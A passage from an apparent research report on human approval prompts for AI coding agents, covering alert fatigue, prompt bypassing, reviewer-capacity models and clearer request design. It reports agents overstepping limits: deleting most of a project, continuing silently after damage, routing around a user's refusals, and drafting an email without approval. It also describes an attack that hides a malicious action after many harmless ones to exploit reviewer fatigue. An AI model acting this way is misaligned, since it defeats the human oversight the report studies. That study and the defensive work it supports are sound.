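These students did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they knew exactly what to look for and saw it often. About 37% of their warnings listed a risky permission. Even so, their performance fell substantially. Students who rejected an app had to find another one, which gave them a reason to give in, and those who installed a risky app suffered no harm that could have taught them to be more careful.

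In the other experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on each of five days and looked at pictures of warnings, each shown four times a day. Their brains responded less to repeated warnings, and their eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen, down from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software, which let them separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

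Earlier laboratory work found a similar effect. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### Alerts for doctors and nurses

Medical software warns clinicians about drug interactions and allergies, and reminds them about vaccines and tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at family health centres in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

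The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Drug alerts showed similar but weaker patterns, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

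These figures compare clinicians with each other, so they do not prove that one more reminder would make a given doctor ignore the rest. When Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time, acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

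*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a detailed review of medical records, found that only 7.3% of drug alerts were clinically appropriate. Doctors who had learned to dismiss these alerts were usually right to do so, but the review attributes some of their mistakes to habitual overriding.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Clinicians apparently distinguished between cases, since they overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before but only 4% when the patient had not. They accepted 60% of alerts in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign of a decline, although the clinicians who received the alerts may have changed.

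The form of an alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a specialist hospital's system stopped 1% of questionable prescriptions with a reminder, 54% with a warning and 97% with a mandatory alert. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of all alerts, so rare alerts can be effective. But the 97% may reflect how hard these alerts were to bypass rather than how closely people read them.

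### Habituation, fatigue, justified trust and rarity

At least four different things could make people refuse fewer requests over time, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why the person refuses less | What should restore scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a familiar-looking request weakens | Requests that look different |
| Fatigue | Careful reading takes effort, and the person is tired | A rest, even if the requests look the same |
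| Justified trust | The agent has a record of safe behaviour | A serious mistake, or a change to an untested agent |
| Rarity | Harmful requests are so uncommon that the person stops expecting them | More frequent harmful requests, real or simulated |

Fatigue and habituation are easy to confuse because a night's rest helps with fatigue and also reverses some habituation, so either could explain why people recover after a break. An experimenter could separate them by changing how the requests look without giving people a rest.

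The effects of trust and rarity are harder to separate, because both appear when request after request turns out to be harmless. With justified trust, a person decides that reading isn't worth the effort and could resume at any time. With rarity, they may overlook a harmful request even while looking for one. Paying people for each harmful request they catch would help to distinguish the two, because a jump in detection would mean they had been choosing not to read. Ancker and colleagues mention a third possibility, probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved right. Someone who did this when 1% of requests were harmful would refuse only about 1% of them.

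A run of harmless requests is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 are all harmless. A developer would need to see 299 harmless requests in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. They would also have to know that those requests were harmless, and they wouldn't know this if they had approved them without reading them.

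The evidence for habituation is strongest in the security experiments, because changing the look of a warning slowed the decline and the experiments included new pictures to check for tiredness. The rarity of risky warnings cannot explain the students' behaviour, since more than a third of their warnings were risky. Trust does not explain it well either, because the students still rated the risky permissions 6 out of 7 for concern at the end of the study.

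The comparison with human authors is evidence against fatigue among the code reviewers, but habituation and justified trust are both still possible explanations. The clinical studies suggest that people ignore alerts that contain no new information, often with good reason. Fatigue may be lower where people have stopped relying on the alerts. One clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

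Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these four explanations, because a tester who had handled 50 prompts had experienced more repetition, done more work and seen more harmless commands than one who had handled five. Trust might explain why testers stopped reading, but it would not make their approval of the planted command correct, because that command was just as dangerous late in the session as early.

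People may also approve requests because they are in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* lists delivery pressure, along with habit and fatigue, as a reason for repeated approvals. Knowing about the dangers does not seem to help much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

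### How people escape the prompts

Many people turn off some or all approval requests. Claude Code users can write rules that allow certain shell commands, choose "don't ask again" when a prompt appears, or start the agent in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

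A rule that allows every Python command also allows one that deletes `exports` or sends a file of passwords to a stranger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. The developer agrees to one command and gets no chance to object to later ones like it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done damage. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain a command's effects played a part in 31. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports show that people turn protection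 off to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. They cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, describes nurses who ignored frequent false alarms and staff who deliberately disabled the alarms.

A detection rate doesn't count harmful actions that run without a prompt. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, and people refuse 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, then people stop about 10% of all harmful actions. The people most tired of prompts are the most likely to have turned them off, so the average detection rate among those who still receive prompts may look stable even as oversight declines. Bypassing checks is less dangerous on an isolated machine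 that holds nothing valuable, but Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran on one.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users at a time when the product still required manual approval by default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

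Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight requires a person to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action.

This is a serious objection to treating automatic approval as neglect. However, some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if people watched no more closely, because users who have turned requests off can't redirect the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The users with 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been different from the start.

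The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%) and the user having enough help to continue alone (7%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. These interruptions usefully keep the work on course, but they are poor evidence that people would catch the deletion of `exports`.

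A person watching an agent can also interrupt it too late. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion takes less than one second. Watching, like a planned checkpoint, therefore suits mistakes that someone can undo. These are by far the most common mistakes, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible.

The survey by Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy in a given kind of work tended to examine approval requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This casts doubt on the idea that experienced users compensate for giving agents more freedom.

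### A threshold or a gradual decline

None of these studies found a number of requests up to which people read reliably and after which they stop, so designers have no established limit to stay below. Anthropic reported "50 or more" prompts as a category and published no figures for 20, 40 or 60 prompts that would show where detection fell. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes the same gap in hospitals, where there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate.

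The studies that measured scrutiny at more than two points suggest that it declines gradually. Approval rates rose unevenly, without one large jump, across the ten parts of the code reviewers' history: 28%, 27%, 30%, 28%, 33%, 36%, 33%, 34%, 39% and 42%. The students' rejection of risky apps also fell over three weeks, but the equation used to describe the decline assumes a smooth curve, so it could not have revealed a sudden drop.

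The starting level and the speed of decline varied widely. Students who knew the four forbidden permissions began at 87% and lost about a third of that over some 70 warnings. Testers who did not know that a dangerous command was coming began at 17% and seem to have lost most of that within a single session. Fifty requests is therefore not a safe daily allowance. Reducing requests from 60 to 40 may help, but it is not enough for someone who misses most harmful actions among the first few requests.

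A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individuals. Suppose ten developers each read every request carefully until they abruptly stop, one after 10 requests, the next after 20, and so on up to 100. Their average detection rate would fall steadily even though each developer stopped suddenly. Anthropic showed each tester only one harmful request. To find out whether individuals decline gradually or suddenly, researchers would have to show each person harmful requests repeatedly over weeks.

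## Calculating how many requests one person can review

The number of approval requests a person can review depends on how long each one takes and how much attention the person has left. Time is easier to calculate. If the developer had to approve all 300 actions, at 80 seconds each including the time to get back to other work, the requests would take 6 hours 40 minutes, which is longer than the developer's six-hour day.

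### Utilisation and queues

Utilisation is the share of the available time that a person spends busy:

utilisation = number of requests × time per request / time available

Reviewing all 300 requests at 80 seconds each would take 24,000 seconds, which is 111% of the 21,600 seconds in the developer's day. The developer would fall further behind as the day went on. Even 270 requests would fill the whole day.

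*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The developer would reach 70% at 189 requests.

Waiting times also rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. Requests come irregularly, so some arrive while the developer is still dealing with an earlier one. The developer can clear the backlog only in spare time, and at 95% utilisation a six-hour day has just 18 minutes of it. A standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives the average wait before a review starts:

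average wait = time per request × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

| Requests per day | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 50% | 1 min 20 s |
| 189 | 70% | 3 min 7 s |
| 216 | 80% | 5 min 20 s |
| 243 | 90% | 12 min |
| about 257 | 95% | about 25 min |

Going from 135 to 189 requests adds less than two minutes to the average wait, while going from 243 to 257 adds about 13 minutes. These are long-run averages for agents that keep sending requests while they wait for answers. If agents stop working until they get an answer, overloading the reviewer leaves agents idle and work unfinished instead of creating a long list of waiting requests.

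A low average workload can also be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses tests with a single robot to estimate that one operator helping ten robots when they need it would be busy 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't give a maximum for how many alerts could arrive together or how long a robot could wait.

Long queues can make reviews less careful as well as delay them. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that either does each task by hand or checks an AI system's attempt at it. Using AI can shorten the average time people spend on a task but lengthen the average wait. When the queue is long, every extra minute spent on one review delays all the tasks behind it, so it can be rational to check less carefully. For approval requests, this would mean that people check least carefully when the agents are busiest.

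A designer should start from the time the person can spare. A developer who spends an hour a day on requests can answer 45 if each one interrupts other work, or 165 by answering them in five sittings. Time alone would therefore allow many requests if they arrive in batches.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approached the same problem by asking how many robots one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. They calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to deal with it:

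fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A car has almost no neglect time, so a person can drive only one at a time. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

Each of the developer's agents must average 216 seconds per action to complete 100 actions in six hours. If the developer spends 80 of those seconds on a request, the neglect time is 136 seconds and fan-out is 216 / 80 = 2.7, so the developer cannot keep up with three agents that ask for approval of every action. If each agent asked only ten times a day, fan-out would be 27.

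Interaction time grows with the number of agents, so the figure of 27 is not a sound basis for hiring. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots to check and their situations differ more. Giving the command is a minor part, so a faster "approve" button would save little time. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns after about eight robots, though they thought this number depended heavily on the task.

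People also leave robots alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user, and the results were much too high. Real users redirected robots before the robots got stuck, and set shorter goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Developers who keep checking on their agents would likewise have a lower fan-out than one calculated from the agents' request logs.

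Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An experiment measured this waiting with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. A drone that needed attention waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator was free but had not noticed the problem. Including these delays lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

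The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but its operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

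If each of the developer's requests went unnoticed for an average of one minute, fan-out would fall from 2.7 to 136 / 140 + 1, or just under 2. A good notification can prevent much of this delay, but it can't help when an agent goes wrong without asking for anything, which is closer to what happened with many of the drones.

Researchers still use fan-out for planning. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment, based on pilot tests in which each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. But fan-out only measures how many robots a person can attend to, not whether their decisions get worse as they make more of them.

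### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose decisions get worse as requests accumulate. Reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the request's position n in the sequence:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

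Turan combined this reviewer with a screen that used rules or a language model to score each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review. The test set had 125 coding actions chosen to be difficult, and Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. The simulation varied the threshold to find the share of actions the reviewer should see.

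| Capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything lets more harm through than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. When the screen sends the reviewer fewer actions, more dangerous ones go through unreviewed, but when it sends more, the reviewer gets tired and misses more of the dangerous ones. Suppose that reviewing a harmless action just before ten dangerous ones, all in the range where reliability is falling, lowers the chance of catching each by two percentage points. The reviewer then catches 0.2 fewer dangerous actions on average. The screen should send the reviewer an action only if it is likely enough to be dangerous to make up for that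 loss.

The screen must therefore do better than chance. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so sending fewer actions picked at random would always reduce the number caught. The best share to send also depends on the mix of actions. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, but only 1% of the developer's are, so a good screen could send the developer a far smaller share.

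Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, an attacker hid one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. When the screen sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the screen sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but its chance of success reached 80% with about 250.

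Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. The finding that more review can be less safe follows from that assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The starting value is optimistic, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The model has no breaks or nights, so it cannot show whether 50 requests over a week are easier to review well than 50 in an hour.

### Disagreement about what is dangerous

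A reviewer's reliability also depends on who decides which actions are dangerous. Turan had three reviewers label each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.52 is usually described as moderate. The number of actions they labeled safe ranged from 45 for the most cautious reviewer to 87 for the most permissive.

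All three reviewers were language models playing a role: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The figure therefore shows how much the answer varies with a model's instructions, and doesn't measure disagreement among people.

Some informal evidence suggests that people disagree too. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game that people played more than 40,000 times. Players disputed several of the game's answers because the commands lacked context. In one case, an agent asked to read a settings file where many developers keep passwords for online services. Whether this was dangerous depended on what that user kept in the file. A reviewer who approves such a request may have missed a threat or may know that the file is harmless, so the accuracy of a calculated detection rate depends on how accurately the requests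 were labeled.

### The developer's 300 actions

Suppose the developer's attention follows Turan's model with a capacity of 25, and the three harmful actions are equally likely to appear anywhere in the day. If the developer reviews all 300 actions, the average reliability is 32%:

- the first 25 requests have a reliability of 100%;
- the next 40 average 59%;
- the last 235 have a reliability of 20%.

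The developer catches an average of 0.96 harmful actions out of three. If a screen forwards only 40 requests, containing an average of 2.7 of the harmful actions, average reliability rises to 94% and the developer catches about 2.5.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment did much worse than Turan's imaginary reviewer, so the next table repeats the calculation with the testers' detection rates of 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest.

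| | Review all 300 | Review the 40 that the screen passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 80 seconds each | 6 h 40 min | 53 min |
| Harmful actions the developer sees | 3 | 2.7 |
| Caught, with Turan's curve (C = 25) | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Caught, with 17% and then 5% | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Screening more than doubles the number of harmful actions caught in both cases, and it saves nearly six hours. But at the testers' rates, the developer still approves more than 2.2 of the 2.7 harmful actions that the screen sent for review. Even if the developer saw only the three harmful actions, they would catch 0.51 of them at a 17% detection rate.

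By these figures, cutting the 40 requests to 20 would not help, because both numbers are below 50. Doubling the starting rate to 34% would double the number caught. In the browser game, people caught about two-thirds of threats, and at that rate the developer would catch 1.8 of the 2.7. That rate may be too high for everyday work, since players of a game about dangerous commands presumably expect to find some. Still, the result suggests that the starting rate can vary greatly with circumstances.

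The benefit of screening also depends on which requests the screen removes. If it chose 40 of the 300 actions for review at random, those 40 would include only 0.4 harmful actions on average. The developer would then catch an average of 0.38 harmful actions with Turan's curve and 0.07 with the testers' rates, fewer than if they reviewed everything.

### Adding reviewers

An organisation can add reviewers to share the requests or to check each one twice. Sharing solves the time problem, because six people could each review 50 of the 300 requests in 67 minutes. If detection follows Turan's curve, 12 people reviewing 25 requests each would catch all three harmful actions. At the testers' rates, sharing among six people raises the average number caught from 0.21 to 0.51. Sharing among more people would not raise it further, because each reviewer is already at the starting rate of 17%.

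These calculations assume that any reviewer can judge any request. A colleague who has never worked on the project may not know that `exports` holds customer records, and would need extra time to find out. Teams also have to coordinate. Cummings and Mekdeci's *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* uses a simulation to study whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' individual efforts.

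Checking each request twice could raise the detection rate, but only if the second reviewer notices what the first one missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the relevant formula:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two reviewers each catch 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of them. Together they catch the other 31%, or 0.84 of the 2.7 harmful actions that the screen passes on. If the second reviewer catches only 5% of what the first missed, the pair catches 21%, or 0.57 of the 2.7. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the commands that its classifier had missed. Two people who read the same unclear description are likely to make the same mistake, so the second check will be more useful if the second reviewer looks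 at different evidence, such as the contents of the directory.

A second check also doubles the reviewing time and, if either person can block an action, increases the number of useful actions refused. In systems of several agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists as one way such systems fail. When reviewers are overloaded, pausing the least important agents may be better than adding people who don't know the work.

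### How much review a reliability target needs

A designer can also calculate how much human review an organisation needs to reach the reliability it wants. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 agent systems that audited medical records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the case went to a clinician if that confidence was below a threshold.

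The overall reliability of such an arrangement is:

reliability = (share accepted without review × share of those that are correct) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375. An arrangement qualified only if it exceeded the target by more than chance would likely explain.

Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted when it was wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed a clinician to review more than 90% of cases.

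No clinicians took part in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer gets 90% of cases right, so no arrangement could be more than 90% reliable. They also calculated that, to meet the 76% target, reviewers needed to be right in 68% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4. These are rates of correct answers, so they aren't comparable with detection rates.

Better reviewers cannot make an arrangement reliable enough if it sends them too few of the agent's mistakes. GLM-5.2's threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to qualify. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, because its confidence ratings took only five different values and so allowed only a coarse threshold.

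The calculation also assumes that reviewers do equally well however many cases they see. With Sonnet 5, 29.6% of the 375 test cases, or 111, need review. If one clinician reviewed them all in a row and followed Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, their success rate would average 52%, below the 68% they need. Spreading the reviews over five days would mean about 22 a day, which is within that capacity. But this assumes the clinician recovers fully each night, and the students in the study of security warnings recovered only partly.

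## Writing clear requests and testing whether they are read

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending people fewer requests may not be enough. Clearer requests may help people catch more of these commands. Test requests, which are harmless but made to look dangerous, can measure what share people catch.

### What a person needs to see

Many requests show little more than a command. To judge a request, a person needs to know what the action will change, why the agent proposed it, whether it can be undone, and how much approval would permit.

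Such requests played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues examined. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The script's only effect was to change that word, but the user had to work that out from the code. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to understand, because it runs whatever code the setup file contains.

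A request should also say whether the action can be reversed. Among the reported accidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome was known, 40% caused permanent loss and only 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so people can't rely on the agent to alert them.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that requests approval for access to files instead of for commands. If any program tries to read the user's private key, the request names the key file. YoloFS also holds back changes until the user has seen a list of the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests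 to the user.

However, describing an action's effect is not enough. The requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* described effects in plain language, but people still approved much of the overreach. A request for the lounge pass could also have included the fact that the user never asked for one, but the study did not test this.

*Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. About a third said they skimmed requests, 31.8% said they checked the named file, and 25.2% said they concentrated on the command or title, so the most important fact should come first. More than three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They can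 do this only if they recognise such requests, so a request to delete something should use the word "delete".

### What "yes" and "no" cover

The Codex request also included an option to let Codex run `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, without asking again. Choosing that option would have permitted much more than changing one word.

Michael and Roesner found other permissions with unclear limits when they tried commercial agents in mid-2026. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot sometimes treated the user's instructions as implied approval, and once created an email draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they could find no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept their access when reopened. A request should therefore show when a permission ends and where the user can cancel it.

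Refusals can be unclear too. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The study recommends giving people separate options for refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and for ruling out any approach that needs the password.

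### One request, rewritten

Here is an opaque request to delete `exports`:

> Run `rm -rf ./exports`? Clean up leftover output.
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again for `rm` / No

A clearer version might look like this:

> **Permanently delete the folder `exports`?**
>
> **Contents:** 214 files (3.1 GB), mostly customer records. Last changed yesterday. They existed before this task began.
>
> **Task:** You asked the agent to free disk space. You did not name this folder.
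>
> **Undo:** Not possible. The software found no backup.
>
> **Permission:** This folder only, this time only.
>
> Delete / Compress instead / Keep this folder / Keep all files that existed before this task

The second version has just under 70 words and takes about 17 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That fits within the 20 seconds assumed earlier for reading a request and deciding, but leaves only about 3 seconds for the decision. The longer text is worth showing only for actions that are hard to reverse or outside the task.

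Ordinary software, not the agent, should supply the facts wherever possible. It can count files, compare dates and look for a backup. Recognising customer records is harder, although column headings such as "name" and "email" would help. The agent called these files "leftover output", and a person who reads that first may not check any further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

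None of these studies compared detection rates for opaque and clear requests, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, though, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of changes) were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Seeing concrete changes may encourage closer reading, or careful developers may both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely.

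### Changing the look, forcing a delay or requiring typing

Some designers try to keep people's attention by making a warning harder to dismiss. The best evidence is on changing the warning's appearance. In the three-week experiment with students' phones, varying how the warnings looked prevented about two-thirds of the decline in rejections of risky apps, but the experiment was too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variation too.

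A forced delay gives people time to read, but they can look at another window until the button becomes active. Requiring someone to type a folder's name, such as "exports", makes them notice the name, but they can type it without thinking about what the folder contains. A better check would ask about the details of the request, such as which of three kinds of file the agent is about to delete. The answer would change each time, as it did in McFarlane's matching tasks.

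Mitchell and colleagues list several mechanisms of this kind. In one, people record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. In another, they answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The paper does not test these proposals on approval requests. It cites early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Developers who dislike a check may turn it off, as many already do with ordinary prompts.

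A check that adds ten seconds per request takes 50 minutes a day if it is used on 300 requests, but less than a minute if it is used only on five irreversible actions. Keeping the check rare should also slow habituation, though whether that benefit lasts has to be measured.

### Why the log is not enough

The approval rate cannot show whether people read requests, because one reviewer may detect all the harmful actions while another with the same rate detects none. Decision time is more informative, but mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves the 70-word request in two seconds has not read it, but someone who takes five minutes may have examined the folder or been doing something else.

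Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or review times that don't rise when the actions become more complex. Another warning sign is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. A manager can use these patterns to decide where to look. But reviewers who know that the software times their answers can wait before pressing "y".

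### Projected threats at airports

Airports use a more direct test called threat image projection, in which X-ray systems insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into images of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that regulations in many countries require it. Security screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was projected.

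Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected threats into 2.9% of bags. They also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

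However, screeners detected projected threats more often than real objects. Some projected images are unrealistic or easy, and in another study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third looked artificial. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had seen the same images before, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Planting test requests among an agent's real ones would probably also overstate how often reviewers catch real problems, especially if they learn to recognise the tests.

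The hit rate also needs a second number beside it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that cabin-baggage screeners raised the alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags with no projected threat. A screener who raises the alarm often will catch more test images without being better at recognising threats. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend measures that use both rates, such as:

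d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose two developers each refuse half of the test requests, but one refuses 5% of harmless requests and the other refuses 50%. Their d′ scores are 1.64 and 0. The score of 0 means the second developer cannot tell test requests from harmless ones.

### Running the test with an agent

A test request should resemble something the agent might propose, such as deleting a folder that contains customer records. The software must not carry out the action, even if the reviewer approves it. It should also hide the test from the agent, which might otherwise change its plans after a refusal. As soon as the reviewer answers, the software should tell them it was a test, so that nobody wastes time investigating the request.

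Reviewers should know that tests occur but not when. Secret tests could make them feel tricked and less willing to trust real requests. Open testing has drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could later use the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their test scores. Reviewers judged this way may learn to pass the tests instead of reading requests properly.

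Reviewers may also assume that any alarming request is a test and approve it carelessly. Airports have a related problem. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may think a bag is safe once they learn that no image was projected onto it. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this. A software team could similarly have a colleague plant a dangerous command in a disposable copy of a project.

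Tests partly offset these drawbacks by making requests that look harmful more common. A developer who sees one such request in a hundred might read more carefully if tests raised that to three or four.

### How many test requests

With few tests, the result depends heavily on luck. The usual margin of error, which covers the true rate about 95% of the time, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

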